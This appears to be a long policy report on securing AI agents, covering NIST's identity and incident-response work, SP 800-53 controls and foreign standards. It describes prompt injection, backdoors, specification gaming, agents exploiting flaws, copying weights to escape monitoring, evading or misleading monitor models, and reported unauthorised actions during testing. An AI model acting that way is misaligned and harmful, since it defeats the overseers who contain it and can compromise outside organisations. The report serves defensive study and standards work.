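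Much of this reverses the practices in the August post. Separate identities replace shared passwords and users' local accounts, temporary access replaces permanent keys, and approval for high-stakes actions replaces constant prompts. The tamper-evident log goes further, because in the insurer's case it would let an investigator show that nobody had later removed the request for the fraud team's file.

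The tenets apply to consumers' agents as well as companies' own, although the concept paper had left public-facing agents for possible later work. The wider scope makes the project more useful to banks and online shops, but it also brings in the agents that an organisation controls least. An insurer that registers its own claims assistant, for example, can't make a customer register the agent that files a claim.

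NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Instructions and filters might usually stop the claims assistant from asking for the fraud team's file, but a correct access rule blocks the request every time.

### Where current technology falls short

Biometric Update reports that NIST has acknowledged that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The article doesn't specify where they fall short, but the August post gives a reasonable indication.

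Delegation is probably among the weakest areas. Transaction Tokens are still in development, and NIST describes Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), a standard for identifying programs across several systems, as "emerging". It is difficult to give consumers' agents separate identities while FIDO's work is at an early stage. NIST says standards for human approval may not exist, and developers are still forming good practice. Specialists also haven't agreed on a standard way to deploy agents, which makes agents on users' own computers harder to manage.

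The basic technology for minimal and temporary access is available, but many organisations don't use it consistently. A new standard would do little to help a company that already has short-lived tokens but still gives its agents permanent keys because they are quicker to set up.

The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, is more doubtful about how far existing frameworks can be extended to agents. It had planned to add agents to its list of digital identity risks but found that they were different enough to need a separate list. Biometric Update reports that agents can last for seconds or indefinitely, have no fixed location, and are easy to copy in large numbers. Kantara also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust and authorization stays the same.

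This contradicts NIST less than it may seem to. Kantara was assessing a framework for identifying risks, while NIST is writing mainly about technical protocols, which it agrees will have to evolve. A SPIFFE credential can identify a program that runs for ten seconds, but it doesn't show when a new model has made the agent more capable than anyone expected when they set its permissions. An organisation would have to review those permissions whenever it changes the model or adds a tool.

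Readers raised a related objection in the comments on the August post. One pointed out that a system authorizes an agent at a particular moment, after which the agent may switch tools or delegate to another agent. Every identity and permission can be valid even when the work no longer matches what the user intended. Checking each request against the original task would help, as it does for the insurer, but only if someone has defined the task precisely enough.

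### The planned practice guide

The project's final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series. It will describe example systems that the NCCoE has built in its laboratories from commercially available products, including their architectures, build instructions and the lessons learned. The demonstrations will cover both companies' and consumers' agents. Booth and colleagues also want to pass their findings to standards organisations, which could help close some of the gaps.

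The project was still at an early stage in mid-November 2026. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" and referred to a "potential" project. The NCCoE had published a summary of the responses to the concept paper and was taking further comments on a rolling basis. David Soto, head of security at the company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". He wants agencies to revise existing rules and policies to explain how they apply to agents.

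NIST's guide will show companies how to build a system but won't require them to build one. NIST says that naming a product in its documents is not an endorsement, and that organisations must assess their own risks. A government customer could cite the guide in a contract, but an assessor would find it easier to check a supplier against a numbered control, such as the least-privilege rule in SP 800-53, than against an example design.

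## NIST's consultation and security controls for agents

As of December 2026, NIST has not published any numbered security control written specifically for AI agents. During 2026 it consulted on agent security, launched an initiative on agent standards and continued adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI systems. All of this work is voluntary or unfinished. But federal agencies must already follow SP 800-53, and its existing controls apply to agents' accounts as well as people's.

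### The request for information

NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, opened the consultation on 8 January with the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026), docket NIST-2025-0035. Comments closed on 9 March. NIST (2026) announced that they would inform voluntary guidelines. The consultation covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

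NIST set aside ordinary software flaws and described three kinds of risk that come from the model inside an agent:

- **Hostile data.** An attacker corrupts the data used to train the model or plants instructions in something the model reads later, as in prompt injection.
- **Backdoors.** Someone deliberately builds hidden behaviour into a model, which a particular phrase might trigger.
- **Harmful behaviour without an attack.** A model that nobody has tampered with may still cause damage, for example through specification gaming, in which it meets the literal terms of a goal in a way nobody wanted.

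Filters for malicious text can help against hostile data, but they can't prevent harmful behaviour that occurs without an attack, because there is no malicious text to find. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the possible damage in all three cases.

The request contains 24 main questions, and NIST asked respondents with little time to concentrate on nine. Three of the nine cover how to constrain an agent's access to its environment, how to modify that environment to make it safer, and how to monitor it. NIST also asked how far organisations can already undo an agent's unwanted actions. Undoing actions would complement permission limits, but it isn't always possible. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't recall an email that someone has already read.

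Other questions cover how agents interact with outsiders, login systems, machinery and other agents, and whether monitoring creates legal or privacy problems. Monitoring could well create such problems if an organisation follows the six-agency guidance and logs every prompt and retrieved document, since these often contain personal information.

### Agreement on principles, disagreement on rules

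*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), counted more than 80 substantive submissions. In May, NIST staff published their own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement that agents create new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents also largely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Egan and Withers similarly write in *Agent Security RFI*, a submission from the Center for a New American Security, that many of the underlying security questions are not new.

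Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Amazon and Microsoft both took this position, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Several companies, including the AI search company Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer of enforcement that follows fixed rules and operates outside the model. Two think tanks cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90 percent of the time.

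Respondents disagreed more about how detailed and binding the government's advice should become. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, wants federal purchasing rules to require compliance with updated NIST standards. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also proposes a purchasing standard of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy its task requires. This differs from least privilege. For example, an agent that needs permission to pay invoices might still have to ask before each payment.

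The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a technology trade group, took the opposite view, arguing that blanket rules could hold back useful agents "without meaningfully improving privacy and security outcomes". Anthropic (2026) warns that overly prescriptive policies could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. Anthropic and CCIA's members would have to comply with such rules, but a recent change to MCP gives Anthropic's warning some support. MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol 20 months after its launch, so a detailed federal rule on protecting session IDs would soon have been out of date. A rule requiring every agent to have its own identity would still apply.

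The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) calls for more precise rules, including maximum lifetimes for agents' tokens, with most expiring within minutes. The foundation's members had seen companies store agent tokens that stayed valid for four months. An assessor can easily check a numerical limit, but an agent that works for several hours would need a way to renew its token. The foundation also asked NIST to recommend alternatives to API keys, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic still required keys for most direct access to their models.

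Detailed standards also affect competition. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several respondents promote their own approach to agent identity, and that other companies would have to build around whichever one NIST chose. The OpenID Foundation's submission cites its own federation standard as an example. ACT, a trade association for app developers, was the only respondent to warn directly that guidance designed around the largest cloud companies could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't consider this a major problem yet, because the respondents come from many parts of the industry and no single part is concentrated enough to dictate the result.

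They also doubt that keeping a standard voluntary makes much difference. Courts may treat a NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require it. Even if the trade associations succeed in keeping the guidance voluntary, their members might still have to follow it.

### Harm within an agent's permissions

Respondents also differed on what usually goes wrong. FDD says most agent failures are "authority failures", in which an agent was allowed to do something it should never have been allowed to do, but it gives no count of failures to support this. It cites the security company Koi, which found 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 in ClawHub, a marketplace for agent software. The add-ons gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach, so an agent with fewer permissions would have exposed less.

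Anthropic emphasises cases in which an agent causes harm while staying within permissions that someone deliberately gave it. In one, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person, meaning only the messages that meet both conditions. Suppose 400 messages are from the last month, 60 are from that person, and 15 are in both groups. The user wants to delete 15 messages, but an agent that deletes everything in either group removes 445. The agent needs permission to delete emails whichever way it reads the request. Showing the user a list beforehand would help, as would a folder from which the user could recover the other 430.

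In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. Blocking its access to the offer letters, as FDD might suggest, would help in this case. But it wouldn't solve the wider problem that combined data can reveal sensitive information, which NIST's identity project also raised.

FDD proposes starting from the worst outcomes and designing the system so that they cannot happen, a method it takes from Idaho National Laboratory. An employer, for example, would list the disclosure of salaries as unacceptable, then trace which documents could reveal them. FDD accepts that this works best for clearly defined dangers and recommends monitoring and human oversight for the rest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* likewise calls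 for ways to detect an agent that departs from its authorised purpose, even when its credentials are valid and its permissions legitimate. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since Anthropic also lists least privilege among the established practices operators should use.

However, it affects incident reporting. Federal law defines a security incident partly as something that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority". Anthropic says that an agent using access its user granted arguably has that authority, and notes that all seven examples in NIST's incident response guide begin with an attacker. An agency might therefore not record the 430 wrongly deleted emails as an incident, and the people who review the agent's permissions might never hear about them. The law also counts violations of an agency's security or acceptable-use policies as incidents, so agencies could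 close part of this gap by writing such policies for their agents.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, while the consultation was still open. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work:

1. Helping industry develop standards for agents, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies.
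2. Supporting open-source protocols that communities of developers maintain.
3. Researching agent security and identity.

The National Science Foundation and other agencies are partners. CAISI also planned meetings from April on what prevents particular sectors from adopting AI.

NIST depends largely on other organisations for the first two lines of work. For example, it can help the maintainers of a protocol such as MCP, but can't order them to make authorization compulsory. NIST's publications on these subjects since February include the summary of responses in May, and the design tenets from its identity project and the joint practices on training and testing agents, both in October. These contain analysis and advice, but no technical standards. Standards bodies often take years to agree on a text, so ten months is too short to judge that part of the initiative.

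### The planned control overlays

NIST's overlay project is more likely to produce something an assessor can check. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says this can include selecting controls, modifying them, adding explanations and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue requires an agency to review accounts but lets it choose how often, and an overlay for agents could recommend every 30 days.

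The project released a concept paper in August 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) because of the executive order. The plan published by NIST (2026) in January has five volumes, in this order:

| Volume | Subject | Public material as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Annotated outline |
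| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Annotated outline with sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Concept paper and short description |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Concept paper and short description |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems | Concept paper and short descriptions |

No overlay for agents exists yet, even as a draft for public comment. The most advanced text is the January outline, which NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, describes as an "annotated outline (discussion draft)". The page listed no later draft at the beginning of December. NIST originally hoped to release a public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, but moved the target to the end of June 2026 in its January plan. It still intends to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

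The volume on agents comes last, although agencies are already using agents. FDD asked NIST to prioritize that volume and to publish interim advice for agencies that can't wait for it. The project page lists no interim advice.

The outline on predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants, gives some idea of what the agent volume may contain. It applies the principle of least privilege to "non-human identities", including AI agents. It says organisations should consider giving the programs that train, run and monitor a model their own identities, and should restrict service accounts to specific data sets, model files and computing resources.

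However, NIST puts this advice in the control's discussion, which explains the requirement without changing it. The outline adds discussion text to all 11 of its sample controls and, for one on vulnerability scanning, also recommends when to scan, but it changes none of the requirements. If the agent volume follows the same pattern, it will help assessors interpret existing requirements but add few new ones. The outline is incomplete, though, and NIST invited suggestions for new controls.

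### Who must follow SP 800-53

SP 800-53 gets its legal force from other documents. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires federal agencies to protect their information systems and comply with federal security standards. One of these, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose controls from SP 800-53 according to how much harm a security failure could cause. Agencies may adjust the selection if they document their reasons. The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-130 also requires a senior official to authorise a system before it operates.

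These duties cover systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, and FedRAMP uses the same catalogue for cloud services. Separate CNSS rules cover national security systems. A private company that does no work for the government does not have to follow SP 800-53 unless a contract or another law requires it.

An agency that gives an agent access to one of its systems therefore has to apply that system's controls to the agent without waiting for an overlay. The overlays will be less binding, since NIST says that organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of their suggestions as apply to them. An overlay would probably stay optional until the Office of Management and Budget or an individual agency adopted it, or a contract required it.

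### Three controls as tests of an agent

Under SP 800-53A, NIST's assessment guide, assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the system, then record whether it satisfies each part of a control. The guide has no procedures written for agents, so the following example is an illustration, not NIST's interpretation.

A federal grants office uses an agent to check whether applications to a rural housing programme are complete. The grants system holds applications for three programmes. For each programme, an account can be given permission to read applications, add notes, change award amounts or delete applications, which makes 12 permissions. The agent needs only two of them, the permission to read rural housing applications and the permission to add notes to them.

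**Account management (AC-2).** This control requires an agency to define the types of account it allows, assign managers to them, approve new accounts, monitor and review their use, and remove them when nobody needs them. It covers service accounts, which programs use, as well as personal ones. An assessor would compare the agents running in an office with its list of accounts and check who approved each account. If the office has 14 agents but only 11 agent accounts, at least three agents must be sharing an account or using a person's. AC-2 permits shared accounts if the agency's policy does, so the office fails on this point only if its policy requires a separate account for each agent. An overlay could recommend that policy for every agency.

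Some of AC-2 is written for users who are employees. The agency must notify account managers when users leave or transfer, and coordinate account management with its personnel procedures. An agent's duties may end, or the office may give it a new model or another tool, and the assessor could ask whether these events trigger a review of its account. The control is harder to apply to agents that create other agents. If one agent starts 300 short-lived sub-agents a day, nobody can consider 300 separate account requests. The office could approve a template with fixed permissions and an expiry time, but AC-2 doesn't specify whether approving the template once is enough.

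**Access enforcement (AC-3)** requires the system to enforce the permissions that the agency has approved. It is the easiest of the three to test. The assessor uses the agent's credential on a test copy of the grants system and attempts all 12 operations. Two should succeed and ten should fail. After the credential expires, all 12 should fail. The assessor should send the requests directly to the grants system instead of asking the agent to make them, because the model might decline a forbidden request that the system would have allowed, and the test would then miss the flaw.

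The catalogue's explanation of AC-3 distinguishes active users and processes from passive things such as files and records. Another agent doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it receives a request and then acts with its own permissions. The housing agent might fail to change an award directly but succeed by asking a budget agent to do it. If the housing agent can contact three other agents, the assessor would need to try all ten forbidden operations through each one, which adds 30 tests.

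AC-3 also doesn't test whether the approved permissions are sensible. If the office had approved all 12, a system that allowed all 12 would pass.

**Least privilege (AC-6).** The assessor checks whether the agent needs the permissions it has. The assessor would read the description of the agent's duties, ask its owner to justify each permission and look through the logs. If the agent's account holds five permissions and it has used only two in 90 days, the other three are probably excessive, though one might be for a task that occurs once a year.

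The wording of AC-6 suits a program with fixed steps, but an agent's owner could justify almost any permission by saying the agent might need it. The assessor could then ask for a narrower description of the task, or for a system that grants extra permissions only when the agent requests them.

For moderate-impact and high-impact systems, the agency must also review privileges periodically, at intervals it sets. An annual review would come too late if an agent misused a permission on the day someone added it. An overlay could recommend a review after every change of model or tool, much as the January outline recommends a vulnerability scan after significant changes to a model.

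None of the three tests would catch a prompt injection that misuses the two permissions the agent needs, such as hidden text that makes the agent record an incomplete application as complete. FDD wants assessors to try prompt injection and tool misuse before an agency first authorises an agent and after significant changes to its model or configuration.

Such tests would have to be repeated many times, because an agent that resists an attack once may fail to resist it the next time. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Even at 99.9 percent, an agent that checked 2,000 applications would make two mistakes on average.

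Failing a control doesn't automatically stop a federal system from operating. The agency normally records the weakness and sets a date to correct it, and the senior official may accept the risk in the meantime. The housing agent could therefore keep its three unnecessary permissions for months after an assessor finds them.

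## The October 2026 practices for training and testing agents

Developers run agents long before any government agency assesses them, often with fewer safeguards than the finished product will have. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (16 October 2026) sets out ten practices for this stage. As of December 2026, they are voluntary.

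TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half reached an outside organisation. The article puts the likely total number of cases above 80.

National Law Review calls the document the first government effort on the risks of agents, although the six-agency guidance came out more than five months earlier. CyberScoop, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, described the document more narrowly and accurately as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI model tests.

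The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. In a press release four days later, the NSA strongly encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them (NSA, 2026). An ordinary company probably has no training runs, so the advice on pausing them would not apply, but it could follow the advice on network access.

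### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the scope of the task or ensuring human oversight. A policy may be implicit. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that foreseeably could have led to a control incident but didn't.

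An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the attacker's hidden text is an instruction. The agencies also exclude actions caused by a backdoor deliberately planted in the model. They want a separate category for agents that depart from their task without anyone telling them to, a problem that existing guidance on attackers doesn't cover well.

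The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own. A control incident does not have to involve computer security, for example if an agent moves machinery or makes a payment without authorisation.

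Suppose a developer tests whether an agent can speed up a warehouse's stock software. The agent works on a copy of the software, and its instructions tell it to stay inside the test environment. The definitions would probably apply as follows:

| Event | Who directed it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a web page tells the agent to send the code to an outside address, and it does | An attacker | Cybersecurity incident only |
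| The agent sends the code to an outside computing service because the work would finish sooner there | Nobody | Control incident |
| The agent tries to do this, but the network blocks it | Nobody | Probably a near-miss |
| The developer asks the agent to attack the copy, and it does | The developer | Neither |
| The developer asks the agent to attack the copy, and it attacks the warehouse's real system | Nobody | Both |

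The first two events could look the same in a network log. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what the agent had read beforehand. That may take days, so the developer should stop the agent before anyone classifies the event. The cause matters more when choosing a repair. After a prompt injection, the developer might filter web pages more strictly, but this would not stop an agent that sent the code away on its own.

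Mixed cases are harder to classify. Hidden text might tell an agent to copy one file, and the agent might then break into a second system to get it. The agencies say only that an injected action is not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the break-in could still count as the agent's own departure from its task.

The definition also covers part of the gap that Anthropic had pointed out to NIST, that an agent can do harm while using access its user granted. An event can be a control incident even if the agent had valid permissions. But it is unclear whether the agent that deleted 430 emails it shouldn't have would count, since its user had told it to delete emails and it misread which ones.

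The NSA's press release defines control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". That wording would include prompt injection but might exclude an agent that evaded its monitor without affecting anything else. An organisation that writes the term into a contract should use the document's own definition.

### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA divide the practices into five stages and link them to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The advice in the right-hand column below comes partly from accounts in National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

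| Stage | Practice | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit access, isolate each run and build ways to stop agents |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Score severity, hold drills, use outside auditors and assess risks before each run or group of runs |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's boundary and watch for activity outside it |
| Detect | 4. Security of the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test the monitors with simulated attacks |
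| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve model weights, test environments and logs, including refused actions |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild and check the controls before restarting |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify organisations whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts |
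| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The second practice makes senior leaders responsible for deciding whether a run starts or resumes, and they should allow it only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies leave severity scoring partly to future work, so for now two laboratories may rate the same incident differently.

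### Limiting access during a test

The agencies begin with least privilege, which they apply to information, systems and tools. In the warehouse test, the agent needs to read and change the code, run the tests and download software packages from one site. If the developer's test machine also holds an engineer's password for the company's main code store, the developer should remove the password before the test.

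The agencies recommend that each run use single-use infrastructure where possible, such as a virtual machine that the developer destroys afterwards. Suppose a developer runs a test 300 times in a row with a shared disk. If the agent finds a password in run 12 and saves it to the disk, it can use that password in the remaining 288 runs. With a fresh machine each time, the saved password disappears when run 12 ends. The agencies also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, so that agents running at the same time can't coordinate without authorisation.

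Single-use machines make investigations harder because destroying a machine also destroys the evidence on it. The developer therefore has to send the logs elsewhere during the run and keep the machine if something looks wrong.

The agencies recommend restricting network access to a strict allowlist where possible, so that the agent can reach only the listed addresses. Any traffic the agent needs should pass through a monitored gateway. An allowlist follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but the agent could still misuse a permitted address. If the package site also accepts uploads, the agent could publish the warehouse's code there, so the gateway should allow downloads from the site and block uploads.

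The agencies also want developers to find and restrict the ways an agent could keep working after its run should have ended. They single out copying the model's weights and running a model where nobody monitors it. The developer's permissions, gateway and shutdown command would not apply to a copy on an outside computer.

Agents should also receive clear instructions on the task's scope and limits. Instructions can't enforce those limits, but they make violations easier to identify. If the developer had never told the warehouse agent to stay inside the test environment, it would be harder to say whether sending the code away broke a rule.

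### Expecting agents to find the gaps

Developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" and design their controls accordingly. This reason for least privilege differs from the one in most guidance on agents, which is the danger from outsiders, as in the mailbox and hospital examples. In the warehouse test, an agent may use a forgotten password simply because it helps finish the task, even if no outsider is involved.

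A list of the agent's permissions then understates its access. Let G again be the permissions the operator granted, and let F be those the agent could gain through flaws in the systems it can reach. Its real access is

G ∪ F

where the symbol ∪ means everything in either set. A review of the agent's account covers only G. Reducing G usually reduces F as well, because an agent that can reach fewer systems has fewer flaws to find.

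If an agent can reach six internal services, each with an independent 5 percent chance of containing a flaw the agent could exploit, the probability of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. With two services, it falls to about 10 percent. Repeated runs increase the risk. An agent that finds a particular flaw in only 1 percent of runs has about a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once in 300 runs, so a developer who saw nothing wrong in the first 20 would have learned very little.

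The agencies' word "frequently" is a planning assumption, and practice 1.8 gives no rate. The word may be too strong for a simple agent that sorts invoices. It is more plausible for the agents the document mainly covers, and according to The Vanguard USA, CISA singles out unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. Wrongly trusting an agent is also worse than wrongly expecting it to look for flaws, because misplaced trust may let it into another company's systems, while excessive caution leads the developer to spend too much on isolation.

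Some tests also require dangerous abilities. An agent being tested on finding security flaws needs tools for attacking computers, so the developer can't apply least privilege by removing them. The developer can only restrict which machines the agent can reach with those tools, which makes the network allowlist more important than the list of tools.

Many developers use a second model to monitor what the agent writes, but the agent's text could mislead that model much as a hidden instruction misleads an assistant. According to National Law Review, developers should assume the text may contain an attack on the monitor. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a password that no legitimate task requires. If anyone uses the password, an agent has probably gone outside its intended limits.

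Developers should also "red-team" their controls (attack them to find weaknesses) before relying on them. Both people and AI systems can do this, but the agencies would use AI systems only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. An AI tester is also an agent, so it could cause the kind of incident the testing is meant to help prevent.

### Stopping an agent and starting it again

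Developers need a way to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, a written policy for responding to particular scenarios, and software that enforces the policy automatically. An agent that sends a request every two seconds sends 300 in the ten minutes it might take to reach an engineer. The policy for the warehouse test could be to record a single blocked request, end the run after five, and pause all similar agents if any of them touches a canary. Strict limits will sometimes end a harmless run, and developers may be tempted to loosen them if a long run is expensive to repeat.

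An agent's tokens may still work after its process ends, so the response practices include revoking the credentials it accessed, rebuilding compromised environments and removing anything it left behind, such as hidden communication channels. The developer should also check whether similar agents were involved or had the same weakness.

Before restarting, the developer should rebuild the system from verified copies of the model, its tools and the software around it. National Law Review's account lists permission restrictions, the network allowlist, monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms among the controls to test at this point. In the warehouse case, the developer would try to access the main code store with the agent's new credential and confirm that the store denies access.

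The agencies also recommend checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded steps. This check confirms the repair but can't rule out other escape routes, which the agent may take next time. The developer should record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

Incidents during training need extra care because training changes the model. If an agent broke its limits and scored well on the task, training on that run could make the agent more likely to break them again. Penalising only the runs that a monitor caught might teach the model to avoid the monitor. The agencies advise developers to design a recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

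### Does the document neglect the organisations affected?

The co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga objects in the TechRadar article that the document serves a handful of laboratories, while the incidents hit organisations that weren't training or testing agents. Mitiga is a security company with a commercial interest in the subject.

He is largely right about the document's focus, but he overstates it by saying that the only audience it names is organisations training or testing agents. He himself quotes its sentence about deployers. The agencies also ask developers to set up channels for reports from affected third parties, and to notify organisations whose systems an agent exploited, even if they weren't its final target. But these are steps for the laboratory to take. A hospital that runs no agents would learn what a laboratory ought to tell it, but very little about how to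 detect an agent in its own network.

The hospital can still use NIST's general advice on cybersecurity incidents. As the author says, the event is an intrusion from the hospital's side, and that advice covers intrusions by people or agents. The greater problem is finding out in time. He reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm one that affected three companies. An organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days would have had six days to save the earliest records in the first case and would already have lost them in the second. Notification under the October practices is voluntary unless another rule requires it. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

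Second, he objects that practice 3.2 lists four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but omits identity. He uses "identity" to mean the accounts, access grants and tokens through which an agent acts.

The document addresses agents' access and permissions, though not in practice 3.2. The first practice limits agents' access, the sixth calls for revoking credentials, and the checks before restart include permissions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies also refer to NIST IR 8587, a report on protecting identity tokens.

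The omission of identity from the monitoring list still matters. Suppose the warehouse agent may read from a code store but finds an administrator's key and uses it to change the code there. The gateway detects a connection to a permitted address and, if the connection is encrypted, may detect nothing more. If the agent wrote its own program to make the change, the record of its tool calls may not show the key either. The code store's log, which the agent didn't write, would show at once that someone had used the administrator's key. Adding identity to the list would be a small change, and most organisations already have the logs.

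He also points out that practice 6.4 tells laboratories to revoke only credentials "under the organization's control". This limit is hard to avoid because a laboratory cannot cancel another company's tokens. A stolen token may therefore keep working until its owner hears about the incident, which is another reason for quick notification.

The practices may emphasise laboratories partly because members of Task Group 8 in NIST's AI consortium commented on them. The group is meant for organisations that develop and test highly capable agents.

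The practices could affect other companies anyway. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. It also warns that the agencies' request for developers to preserve detailed logs after an incident may conflict with privacy rules that require companies to delete personal data, so lawyers should settle which rule applies before an incident occurs.

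### NIST's plans for its incident guidance

The October practices build on SP 800-61, NIST's general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced one from 2012, and NIST already plans to revise it again because of AI.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on Internal Report (IR) 8621, announced the plan on 2 November 2026 but gave no date for the revision. The report describes a workshop on 14 May with more than 400 participants and lists future work. It is not a standard or a set of requirements.

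MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Prompt injection would presumably belong in Part A, and the 430 deleted emails in Part B. If NIST writes Part B, it could therefore extend much of the thinking behind the October practices to ordinary organisations.

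The workshop's findings also support part of the criticism about identity. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants discussed better management of agents' accounts, credentials and permissions. They warned that disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent with access to many services. The report lists credential revocation and "authorization-scoped containment" as needing more attention. Under the second approach, responders would cut off everything an agent is authorised to reach, wherever it is running. They could do this quickly only if the organisation already had a complete list of the agent's permissions.

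NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, to cover evidence from AI systems, and it plans a standing group for organisations to share lessons from incidents. Workshop participants wanted a clearer division of responsibilities between AI suppliers and their customers, including contract terms on notification. Such terms would help a company that buys an agent, but an organisation that an agent breaks into during testing usually has no contract with the laboratory running the test.

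## Standards from the United Kingdom, Europe and Singapore

Governments outside the United States also rely mostly on voluntary documents. The United Kingdom published a code of practice for AI security in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a formal standard, EN 304 223, by that December. Singapore issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and security guidance on them in June. As of December 2026, organisations have to follow these documents only if a contract or another law requires it. The EU AI Act is binding, but its cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it doesn't mention permissions.

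### From a British code to a European standard

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on its plans between May and August 2024, and 80 percent of respondents endorsed them, according to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). DSIT published the code on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which later co-wrote the six-agency guidance, helped to develop the code but can't enforce it. The agency is not a regulator, according to its *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*.

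The code is voluntary, but it reads like a binding document because DSIT borrowed the vocabulary of standards bodies, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company that ignores a "shall" does not comply with the code, but it does not break the law by doing so.

DSIT wanted the code to become an international standard and submitted it to ETSI, along with an implementation guide. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025, its own version of the guide in May and the full European Standard in December.

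The UK government promised to update its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to match ETSI's text. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the technology trade association techUK expected this to happen soon, but the code's web page still listed no update in May 2026. The rule on permissions has the same wording in both documents, so the delay does not affect it.

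### What makes EN 304 223 a formal standard
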